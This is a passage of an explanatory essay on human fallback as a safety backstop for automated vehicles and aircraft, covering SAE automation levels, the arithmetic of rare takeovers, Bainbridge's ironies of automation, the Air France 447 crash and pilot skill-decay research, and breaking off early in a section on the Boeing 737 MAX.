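# Human fallback and disengagement as safety backstops for highly automated aircraft and vehicles

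## What a human fallback is and what makes it credible

Human fallback is a person's takeover of control from an automated vehicle or aircraft, or a decision the person makes for it, when the automation cannot continue safely. Airline pilots provide it when an autopilot switches off in flight. So do motorists who take over from self-steering cars when a motorway's lane markings disappear, and remote workers who advise driverless taxis over a data link. Designers and regulators have long counted these trained people as a safety measure. But as automation improves, people get fewer chances to practise and companies have less reason to employ many of them, so they may be out of practice, busy or absent on the rare occasions they are needed. Whether a fallback in that condition should still count as a safety measure, and what would have to support or replace it, is an open question in both aviation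 and road transport.

Disengagement, a related term, means that the automation switches off, or a person switches it off, and it no longer controls the vehicle. Companies testing automated cars in California have had to report disengagements. A disengagement is not the same as a fallback, and either can happen without the other. For example, a driver may switch the automation off just because she wants to drive, and a remote worker may get a stuck taxi moving again with one instruction while the automation stays on.

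### Who does what

The usual vocabulary for road vehicles comes from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Most such systems work only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day they are designed for. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels by how the human and the machine divide the driving task.

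| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting to the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Fallback user |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System, within its design domain |
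| 5, full automation | System | System | System, wherever a human could drive |

At SAE Levels 1 and 2, the car may hold its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver constantly watches the road, judges whether the system is working properly, and corrects it without waiting for an alert. Pilots of an airliner on autopilot have a broadly similar job, although the SAE levels cover only road vehicles.

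A Level 3 system lets the person in the driver's seat stop watching the road. That person becomes a fallback user, who must respond to a takeover request, the automation's signal to resume control. SAE International's standard J3016 calls these a "fallback-ready user" and a "request to intervene". The standard distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, which it compares to noticing a telephone ring without having watched the telephone. A fallback user must also react to an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a takeover request. SAE International says a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. If nobody responds, some vehicles make a controlled stop in their path as a last resort.

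Two further jobs are done from outside the vehicle. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. This work is sensitive to latency, the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance on the driver's screen, or between a command and its arrival. A remote assistant gives the automation information or advice but never drives. In one of J3016's examples, a driverless vehicle stops for an object that its software classes as too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. A second of latency hardly matters in that case, but it could ruin a remote driver's attempt to steer round a cyclist. The assistant's advice is no help, however, when a vehicle skids. In aviation, the term remote pilot covers both people who fly an aircraft from the ground and those who supervise it from there.

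All these labels describe what a design expects of people. SAE International says a level refers to the expected role and "not necessarily to the actual performance" of whoever fills it, so a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on is still the driver under its standard. Calling a car Level 3 is therefore no evidence that its fallback user is awake, sober or able to drive well at two seconds' notice, and someone has to check that separately.

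Regulators are now building on the same distinctions. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. While guidance for the rules was being drafted, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) separated features whose fallback depends on a user from those whose fallback does not. It proposed that both should aim to stop the vehicle in a safe place, while obeying traffic rules, once the vehicle leaves its design domain.

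### Stopping a car, landing an aircraft

J3016 calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or an ADS brings the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure, the vehicle may stop where it is, pull on to the shoulder, or drive itself back to a depot. A Level 3 system may reach this condition itself in some cases, for instance when there is an empty shoulder beside it, and rely on its fallback user in others. A Level 4 system has to reach it without human help, perhaps using a backup battery or a second computer. Its designers may prevent the occupants from taking over, reasoning that a hurried human would add to the risk of a crash. The ability to reach a safe outcome after part of the automation, or its human support, has failed is called degraded-mode autonomy.

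An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. It has to keep flying until it finds somewhere to land, using whatever equipment still works, and it must get down before the fuel runs out. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about industrial control rooms, recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap, and gave "an aircraft in the air" as an example of a process that somebody or something must stabilise instead. An uncrewed aircraft can also lose its data connection to the remote pilot, a failure called lost link, after which only the software on board can land it safely.

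Stopping does not always make a car safe, since it may halt in a fast lane at night or across a railway line. But a car's designer can often ensure that, when no human is available, the result is only a blocked lane and an inconvenienced passenger. To provide the same level of protection, an aircraft needs automation that can carry out a complete diversion and landing.

### Five conditions

For a human fallback to work, five things have to go right:

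1. Recognition: the automation, or a person watching it, notices that the automation cannot cope.
2. Availability: a qualified person is free to respond.
3. Understanding: that person grasps the situation in time.
4. Correct action: he or she then does the right thing.
5. Working equipment: the controls, and any data link, carry the action out.

Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. A skilled pilot cannot help if no warning sounds and the instruments look normal. An attentive remote assistant is no help to a vehicle with thirty others waiting ahead of it. A driver may look up at once and see the lorry, but still need four seconds to work out which way it is moving when only three are available. A remote pilot may choose the right manoeuvre, but the command will not reach the aircraft if the link is dead.

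The chain is also less reliable than any single condition in it. Suppose each condition holds 95 percent of the time, given that the ones before it have held. All five then hold in about 77 percent of cases, so the fallback fails more than one time in five. For it to fail only 1 percent of the time, each condition would have to hold about 99.8 percent of the time. A test that covers only one condition, such as how quickly drivers put their hands back on the wheel, leaves the other four untested, however good the result.

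### The arithmetic of rare takeovers

A simple formula connects the reliability of the person to the safety of the whole system:

harm per hour = rate of situations the automation cannot handle × probability that the human fails × probability that the failure causes harm

The first factor is a property of the automation. The second is the chance that at least one of the five conditions fails. The third depends on luck and on what the vehicle does when no human help arrives.

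An example with invented numbers shows how the first two factors trade off. Suppose the third factor is 1, so that every human failure causes harm. If the automation meets a situation it cannot handle once in 10,000 hours, and the human fails in one of every 100 such situations, harm occurs at a rate of 10<sup>-4</sup> × 10<sup>-2</sup> = 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour. If the automation improves tenfold and needs help only once in 100,000 hours, but the human is out of practice and now fails one time in ten, the rate is 10<sup>-5</sup> × 10<sup>-1</sup> = 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour, and passengers are no safer than before.

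People could plausibly get that much worse because they would so rarely do the job. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year meets a once-in-10,000-hours event every twelve and a half years, or two or three times in a long career. She would meet a once-in-100,000-hours event every 125 years. Most pilots would retire without seeing one, and those who did see one would be handling it for the first time. Experience in service cannot maintain the skill when events are that rare, so whatever the pilot knows about the event has to come from training.

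Setting the third factor at 1 is too pessimistic for a car. If a driverless taxi can stop safely nine times in ten when nobody responds, the factor falls to 0.1 and the harm falls by the same proportion, even if the human performs no better. Degraded-mode autonomy provides this reduction, and a backup computer, unlike a human, does not lose its skills through disuse.

### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983 Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why human performance could be expected to decline. Her argument begins with designers, who regard operators as unreliable and automate everything they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that are often the hardest. Broadly, these tasks are watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

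Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when. Experienced plant operators, she noted, bring a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while novices overshoot and make it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice again. He cannot easily tell whether the swings on his instruments come from the fault or from his own clumsy corrections. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over when something is wrong.

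Knowledge also fades without use. People recall more easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. A classroom course is a poor substitute for that experience. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had learned to run the process manually, which their successors would never get to do.

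A human fallback also needs time to understand the situation before taking over. Operators of manual plants, she reported, would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called to an emergency doesn't have that time and decides on very little information.

Constant watching keeps a person present but does not ensure that they stay attentive. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, published in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms help, but someone must still notice when an alarm has failed. Automation can also hide a developing fault by steadily correcting for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. It is also odd to ask the operator to check the computer's work when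 the company installed the computer because it does the job better.

Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. She held that human operators cannot handle failures that unfold within seconds. The response must be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

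The argument bears on four of the five conditions. It barely addresses availability, because Bainbridge's operator is already in the control room; availability becomes a problem when a company shares a few remote staff among many vehicles. The paper gives good reasons to expect the human factor in the formula to grow, but Bainbridge did not measure how fast skill decays or how often takeovers fail, so the paper cannot be used to calculate the increase. Studies of airline pilots have partly filled this gap. Recent papers still use her reasoning. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes skill decay in automated business processes as a route into vicious cycles, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the irony to people who supervise AI agents.

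### The reply, and how far it goes

One can accept all of this and still favour more automation, because passengers care about the product of the factors. If the automation becomes twenty times better while the human becomes ten times worse, harm falls by half. The human's decline is also limited, because someone who initially fails one in 100 takeovers can become at most a hundred times worse. Automation that improves by more than a hundredfold therefore reduces total harm even with no human to take over.

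I find no flaw in the arithmetic itself, but it defends the automation and leaves the fallback where it was.

In the illustration above, the practised human cut the harm that unaided automation would have caused by a factor of 100, and the rusty one cut it by a factor of 10. A company may claim only the factor of 10 in its safety case, the structured argument that its system is acceptably safe. If it kept using the factor of 100 for the improved automation, it would estimate one harmful event in ten million hours when the true rate was one in a million hours.

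*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models a version of this trade-off for organisations whose staff check work alongside an automated checker. Its mechanism differs slightly from Bainbridge's. While the tool works, a better tool makes additional human skill less valuable, so a manager who fully foresees the consequences may still choose to pay for less practice. In the paper's numerical example, an organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the tool is running, and one with the weakest catches 86.8 percent. When the checker first fails, staff used to the best checker catch 21.5 percent, while staff used to the weakest catch 75.0 percent.

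These numbers come from a model and give some support to each side. If the figures for the first moment of failure lasted through every outage, the better checker would still let fewer errors through overall as long as outages took up less than about 19 percent of the time. In the model, staff also start retraining at once, and the gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods. That helps an office with a backlog of documents, but a pilot whose autopilot has just switched off has only minutes, so the figure at the first moment is what matters for her.

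For the same reason, Gan and Gan reject a promise to retrain as a substitute for existing skill. If training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10 percent of their ability in each period, an organisation that needs one unit of skill throughout must start with 1.372 units. Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, an airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days, and a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. Such rules keep people familiar with the work, but three routine landings are weak evidence that a pilot can diagnose a failure she has never encountered.

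### When one event defeats both

The formula is easy to misapply because its second factor is the probability that the human fails *in the situations where the automation needs help*, and those situations may differ from the ones in which human performance was measured. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event disables several safeguards meant to back each other up. A faulty sensor can feed false data to both the autopilot and the pilot's instruments. A power cut can knock out traffic lights, so that many driverless cars need help at once and overwhelm the staff who advise them, as happened with Waymo's taxis during a blackout in San Francisco.

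Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ordinary trouble arises once in 100,000 hours and the human fails to handle it one time in 100. This causes 10<sup>-7</sup> harmful events per hour. Suppose also that a rarer kind of event, arising once in a million hours, disables the human's displays or data link, so that the human fails nine times in ten. This adds 9 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, which is 90% of the total of 10<sup>-6</sup>. An analyst who had tested people only on ordinary trouble and applied the one-in-100 failure rate to both kinds of event would estimate 1.1 × 10<sup>-7</sup>, about a ninth of the true rate.

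The remedy is to calculate the rate, chance of human failure and consequences separately for each kind of event, then add the results. Consequences may differ greatly between events, since a hundred stopped cars may block fire engines while a single one is a nuisance. The hard part is identifying shared causes beforehand. For example, Bainbridge noticed that an emergency requiring operators to act might also cause them to lose the computer-generated displays they were highly practised in using. She endorsed a suggestion from two engineers at Britain's electricity generating board to wire the most important instruments directly to the plant and use computer screens for the detail.

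## Air France 447 and the loss of manual flying skill

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later, over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected and two co-pilots began flying by hand. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing everyone on board. The BEA, France's civil aviation investigation agency, reconstructed those minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using flight recorders that had spent 23 months on the seabed.

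People who worry about pilots' fading skills have cited the crash ever since. Lack of skill contributed, but so did surprise, bad displays and confusion among the crew, and no one can determine from the accident alone how much each mattered. Experiments on airline pilots help somewhat in separating these factors.

### From the disconnection to the sea

An airliner's computers calculate its speed by comparing the pressure of the oncoming air, caught by small forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes, with that of the still air outside. The A330 has three heated probes, but in high storm clouds ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them. The speed reading then drops sharply, usually for a minute or two, until the ice clears.

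This probably happened to Air France 447 at 35,000 feet, at about 02:10 UTC. The speed shown on the left-hand screen fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot needs consistent speed readings, so it disconnected, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after.

The flight controls also changed. An A330 pilot moves a small sidestick, which sends commands to computers that move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, the computers block any command that would tilt the aircraft too far or raise its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, beyond a safe limit. Without reliable airspeed readings, Flight 447's computers switched to a form of "alternate law". The nose responded to the stick much as before, but the stick controlled roll more directly, and the pilot could now stall the aircraft. In a stall, the angle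 of attack is so large that air no longer flows smoothly over the wing, which loses much of its lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover.

The captain had left for his scheduled rest about eight minutes earlier. The 32-year-old co-pilot in the right seat said, "I have the controls." A gust had rolled the aircraft about eight degrees to the right, and he tried to correct the roll by moving the stick almost from one stop to the other. He also pulled the stick back, and within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute, a rate it could reach only by losing speed.

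His colleague in the left seat, aged 37, called out that they had lost the speed readings. He noticed the climb and told the other man several times to descend. The nose came partway down, but the aircraft kept climbing.

A synthetic voice began repeating "stall" 46 seconds after the disconnection and continued for 54 seconds, but none of the three pilots ever mentioned a stall. The pilot flying set full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and started to fall. When the captain came back, roughly a minute and a half into the emergency, the aircraft was descending at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up and an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

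A BEA simulation of the first 50 seconds shows how little the situation had demanded of the pilot. With no pilot input, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, and its pitch and height would have changed only slightly. The left-hand display showed false speeds for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61. The left one had been correct again for about 15 seconds when the long stall warning began.

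### Which of the five conditions failed

Three of the conditions for a working fallback were met or nearly met. The automation detected that it could not handle the situation and sounded an alarm. Two qualified pilots were awake in their seats, and one took over at once. The engines responded normally, and the control surfaces followed the pilots' stick inputs until the end of the flight.

The crew's actions failed before their understanding did, the reverse of the usual order. The pilot pulled back on the stick within seconds, before anyone could have diagnosed the problem. This created a second, more urgent emergency, which the crew had to understand while still trying to make sense of the lost airspeed readings. BEA concluded that because the crew initially failed to control the flight path, they could not diagnose the problem either. The planners had assumed that a crew would first steady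 the aircraft and then look up the right procedure, so the second step depended on the first.

The accident is also a common-cause failure of the kind described above. Ice disabled the autopilot, made the instruments the pilot needed to take over unreliable, and removed the protection that would have stopped him from stalling the aircraft. A pilot's record of handling ordinary autopilot disconnections is weak evidence of how well he would handle all three problems at once.

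### Thirteen crews who got away with it

Probes had iced up on other flights before Air France 447. BEA studied thirteen similar events in the A330 and the related A340 at five airlines. The autopilot disconnected every time. In one case the false speed readings lasted three minutes and twenty seconds, much longer than on that flight. All thirteen aircraft stayed within their limits, and their crews got the autopilot back.

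Airbus had a procedure for unreliable speed readings. The crew should, from memory, switch off the remaining automatic aids and set a fixed nose angle and thrust, which keep the aircraft safe whatever the speed display shows. They can then look up more exact values in a table. The investigators found no sign that any of the thirteen crews had followed this procedure, and four had not identified the problem correctly. Most held the nose roughly where it was or descended a little, which was enough to keep the aircraft safe.

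The BEA reported that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities regarded the risk as under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft in these cases had strayed far from its path. They concentrated on replacing the probes. The European regulator had confirmed that the failure was severe but decided not to make the replacement compulsory. The first aircraft got its new probes on 30 May 2009, one day before Air France 447 left Rio.

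The investigators chose the thirteen events for their usable data, so the events cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. They do show that pilots kept people alive by leaving a stable aircraft more or less alone, whereas the safety assessment relied on trained crews carrying out the procedure in the manuals.

### What the crew had practised

All three pilots held valid licences and had completed the required training. Each had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator: the right-seat pilot four months before the accident, the left-seat pilot six months before and the captain almost fifteen months before. But the exercise was set just after take-off, and the aircraft stayed in normal control law with no alarms. On the accident flight, the same fault occurred at cruising altitude over the Atlantic, the control law changed and the crew received one alert after another.

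The crew had even less preparation for stalls. The two co-pilots had practised them in basic training and then in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the smaller A320. Those sessions were set at about 10,000 feet, and the trainees knew what was coming. At 35,000 feet the normal angle of attack is much closer to the one that triggers the stall warning, so a pull on the stick that would be harmless lower down can set it off. Neither co-pilot had trained in flight to handle an aircraft manually at high altitude. The captain had once practised a stall at 33,000 feet in a simulator of an older Airbus, the A300, on which he qualified in 1990, but he was out of the cockpit when that experience might have helped.

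The pilots' regular flights had given them little manual practice. In the previous six months the right-seat pilot had logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes around each one, a reasonable assumption for a long-haul airliner, he had done under three hours of manual flying, less than 1 percent of his time in the air and none of it in the cruise. His colleague had made so few landings that he flew the outward leg to Rio to keep his A330 and A340 qualifications current.

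### Skill, surprise, displays and teamwork

Psychologists distinguish startle, a brief reflex triggered by something sudden, from surprise, which comes when events don't match a person's expectations and can last until the person finds an explanation. The autopilot's alarm could have produced both. The right-seat pilot had been uneasy about the storm clouds ahead and had wanted to climb above them. BEA considered surprise natural for any crew in the first three seconds, and blamed his first, excessive pull on startle combined with a lack of high-altitude training. In 2003, both pilots of a Brazilian crew also pulled back when their probes iced over, one of them all the way, but they pushed the nose down hard when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

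Startle may explain why the pilot first pulled back on the stick, but it doesn't explain well why he kept pulling. The investigators could not determine the reason, but they offered several possibilities, including that he was preoccupied with the aircraft's roll or was half-consciously carrying out the climb he had wanted all along.

The displays gave the pilot little help and were sometimes misleading. The crew got no message that the computers had rejected the speed readings. The central alert screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change in control law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilot to fear that he was going too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of crossed bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and returned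 several times. When the long warning began, the bars were directing the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet a minute.

A worse defect was that the stall warning went silent in a deep enough stall, because the computers discarded the sensor readings it depended on whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning restarted when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the readings valid again, and stopped when he raised it. At least twice, he responded to the warning by pulling back, and it stopped.

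Teamwork could still have saved the flight early on. Before leaving, the captain had implied that the right-seat pilot was his deputy, although the left-seat pilot had more than five times as many hours on the aircraft. The left-seat pilot soon took the lead without formally taking command. He could not easily see what the right-seat pilot was doing with the sidestick, since the two sticks do not move together. He was right to call for a descent, but he gave no target for the nose angle and went back to working through the alerts as soon as the climb seemed to ease. Later he briefly took control, and the right-seat pilot took it back without either of them saying anything.

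The crews in the thirteen earlier events were also surprised, had much the same displays and often doubted the stall warning, yet they kept control. Neither surprise nor confusing displays are therefore enough to cause a crash. Many of those pilots had probably trained no more at high altitude than the crew of Air France 447, so a lack of such training was not enough either. Most plausibly, weak handling skill made the first error more likely, while the displays and poor coordination made it harder to correct.

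French courts have also disagreed about the cause of the crash. A court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court accepted that the companies had been imprudent but saw no indisputable causal link with the accident. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court reversed that decision, held the two companies solely culpable and convicted them of involuntary manslaughter. Each received the maximum fine of €225,000, and both said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). If the ruling stands, a company in France that relies on a human fallback will find it harder to treat the fallback's failure as the pilot's responsibility alone.

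### What happens to skills that pilots seldom use

The best-known experiment on skill loss produced a more reassuring result than the accident would suggest, at least for hand-flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. In one condition the autopilot flew, and in another the pilots steered by hand. In the hardest, they steered by hand without the flight director, working from the basic instruments, which pilots call raw data. The scoring, as reproduced by Flight Safety Foundation, an American non-profit, counted the share of tasks in which a pilot made at least one operationally significant error in speed, height or course.

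The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. The mental skills needed for manual flight had declined more. Pilots had greater trouble keeping track of their position without a moving map, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science, a news service of the American Institute of Physics.

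The team also asked pilots what they were thinking about as they flew. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was working tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. This is only a correlation among 16 people, and perhaps weaker pilots daydream more. Still, it suggests that a pilot who follows the flight closely while the autopilot steers may keep some of the mental skill without touching the controls. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, presented the result to the industry as a warning about cognitive skills in particular. Research from the 1970s had similarly found that pilots returning after a break kept well-learned motor skills, but within a few months had become markedly worse at carrying out procedures from memory and keeping their bearings.

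Other studies found a greater loss of hand-flying skill. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. Their performance fell below the standard for the American airline transport licence, which they all held, although they were confident in their ability. In another simulator test, pilots of highly automated aircraft flew a demanding manual task, and an examiner rated a significant proportion of them as poor. Their performance varied with how much they had recently flown by hand. The test recorded control movements as well as the aircraft's path, because two pilots can follow the same path while one makes a few small corrections and the other moves the controls constantly.

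The largest of these experiments compared pilots who practise often with pilots who do not. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument landing approach by hand, on raw data. The instruments show how far the aircraft is from the centre of a radio beam that leads to the runway, and the researchers measured these deviations. They divided the pilots by rank and by fleet. Short-haul crews may land several times a day, while long-haul crews fly only a few sectors a month.

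Long-haul pilots flew the approach less accurately, and a pilot's fleet predicted accuracy better than any other factor in the study. Recent practice mattered more than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school. The study was not a randomised trial of practice, because airlines and pilots decide who flies long-haul. But it casts doubt on using logged hours to judge whether a pilot can serve as a fallback, and the captain of Air France 447 had almost 11,000 of them.

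Differences in measurement may explain much of the apparent conflict with Casner and colleagues. They counted errors big enough to matter in operation, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured every departure from the beam. A pilot can therefore lose some precision without making an error that the earlier study would count. That study had only 16 pilots, so it could also have missed a modest decline. Together, the results suggest that hand-flying becomes less precise without practice but is seldom lost, and that the reasoning that accompanies it deteriorates more easily.

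None of these pilots had to take over a barely stable aircraft at 35,000 feet in the middle of the night, so the experiments probably understate the problem for a case like Air France 447. Even slightly less precise control matters more near the aircraft's limits, where the pilot also has less time to think through and correct a mistake.

Newer evidence mostly agrees, though it is less rigorous. *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), from the aviation training publisher Halldale, described an analysis of flight data at one large airline. Thirty percent of the airline's pilots used excessive, back-and-forth rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. In the accompanying survey, pilots admitted avoiding manual flight because they did not want to trigger alerts in their airline's flight-data monitoring. A survey and one airline's data are not enough to establish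 a "crisis". The rudder figure still matters because it comes from ordinary flights on which nothing had gone wrong and pilots chose when to take over.

### What regulators and airlines have changed

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert in January 2013 that encouraged airlines to let pilots hand-fly when conditions allow, such as in good weather and light traffic. Its 2022 advisory circular on flightpath management went further, treating hand-flying, use of the automation and monitoring as parts of the single job of keeping the aircraft's path and energy where they should be. This approach fits the experiments' distinction between manual and cognitive skills well, since it covers both. Both documents are only advice, however, and an airline can comply fully on paper while its pilots continue to engage the autopilot soon after take-off.

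Regulators issued binding rules on training for the rarer and more dangerous situations. Since March 2019 American airlines have had to give pilots simulator training in full stalls, recovery from upsets (unintended and extreme attitudes or speeds), unreliable airspeed, and hand-flown departures and arrivals. Europe also introduced upset training for airline crews, and since December 2019 it has required new commercial pilots to take an advanced upset course with at least three hours in a real aeroplane, where they can feel forces that a ground simulator cannot reproduce.

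BEA had to end its simulation of the accident 54 seconds after 2.10 because the model of the A330 was not valid beyond the flight conditions that Airbus had tested. Older training simulators built on similar data could take a pilot up to a stall but could not accurately show what followed. American regulators therefore required better stall models in the simulators that airlines use for the new exercises.

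Evidence-based training addresses the predictability of the older sessions, in which crews worked through much the same list of failures each time. Trainers instead choose scenarios from accident reports and operational data, and they grade general abilities such as manual control, workload management and decision-making. A session begins with a realistic flight that reveals the crew's weak points, and the crew works on those in later exercises. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, published a manual on evidence-based training in 2013, and European rules now let airlines use this training in place of much of the traditional recurrent checking.

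If pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear the flight-data alerts, airlines could remove that obstacle to practice by promising not to use the data against individuals. Air France has had such an agreement with its professional bodies since 1974. The airline cannot use flight data to monitor individual crew members' performance, and it may lift their anonymity only under set conditions.

### Can the simulator replace practice in service?

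Given these reforms, an airline might reasonably argue that pilots no longer need to hand-fly with passengers on board. A simulator can present more emergencies in an afternoon than a pilot will meet in a career, including ones that nobody should rehearse on a scheduled flight. Hand-flying a hundred approaches into Paris would have taught the crew of Air France 447 little about stalls at 37,000 feet. Simulators are the main way to practice for such events, and the crew struggled because they had had too little of that practice.

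The argument is weaker for everyday skill. European airline pilots visit the simulator about twice a year whatever fleet they fly, as BEA described at Air France. Yet the long-haul pilots tested by Haslbeck and Hoermann did not match the short-haul pilots, which suggests that those visits are not enough to keep hand-flying sharp. The sessions may have contained too little manual flying, and better ones might close the gap, but an airline that wants to rely on this should first repeat the comparison with its own pilots. Most of the pilots in Halldale's survey did not believe that simulator training alone was sufficient.

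It is harder to say how long the benefit of a session lasts. None of the experiments above retested pilots at intervals after simulator training, so they do not show how quickly the skill fades. The older finding that procedural memory fades within months suggests that pilots who train twice a year may lose much of the benefit between sessions, and more still for exercises they repeat less often. Air France 447 does not settle the question. The pilot flying had practised unreliable airspeed only four months earlier, but the exercise differed so much from the situation he faced that forgetting may have had little to do with his response.

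There is better evidence on whether rehearsed failures prepare pilots for unexpected ones. In an experiment published in 2013, Casner, Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training, including a stall and an engine failure on take-off. When the emergencies were presented as they were in training, the pilots responded correctly and in similar ways. When the same emergencies came unannounced, in more realistic circumstances, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The pilots had learned what to do once they had identified the emergency, but had little practice in identifying it for themselves, which is the condition called understanding in the list of five.

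But the people who write simulator sessions can make them less predictable. In a 2018 simulator study, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained one group of pilots with varied, unannounced control problems and another with predictable ones. The first group coped better when a new problem surprised them. The groups were small and the test came soon after the training, so the study does not show that the advantage lasts six months. Still, the result supports the idea behind evidence-based training and suggests that airlines could get more from the simulator hours they already pay for.

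Simulator tests are also limited because pilots arrive knowing that something will fail within the hour, and no scenario can entirely remove that expectation. They have slept and have probably reviewed their procedures. On Air France 447, the right-seat pilot had been in the cockpit for more than three hours when the autopilot disconnected. His colleague had returned from his rest only about ten minutes earlier and said he had dozed. Inspectors who observe real flights face a similar difficulty because crews know what an inspector wants to see, and France managed only about 80 such inspections a year for Air France's 350,000 flights. To estimate realistically how often its pilots fail at a takeover, an airline therefore has to look at what they did when autopilots disconnected without warning on ordinary flights. Its flight recorders already hold much of that information. Air France had received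 nine reports of unreliable airspeed in the year before the crash, and when it searched its recorded data afterwards, it found six more cases that no pilot had reported through its safety system.

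## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumption that pilots will respond in time

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing another 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down.

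The 737 MAX pilots were already flying by hand when they had to overrule MCAS, software that kept acting on false data, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had to take over from an autopilot that had switched itself off. Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate when it should not, but it rated the hazard as fairly mild because it assumed that pilots would notice and correct the problem immediately. Manufacturers routinely make such assumptions when they certify an aircraft.

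### How a safety analysis counts on pilots

A manufacturer has to show that the worse a failure's effects would be, the less often it will happen. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document, gives these limits:

| Class | Effect on the flight | Permitted average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | About 10<sup>-3</sup> or less |
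| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly with injuries | About 10<sup>-5</sup> or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10<sup>-7</sup> or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10<sup>-9</sup> or less |

A rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> means one event in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than three centuries to reach that total. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a target of one per ten million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal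 share of the target, or 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. Under a separate rule, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

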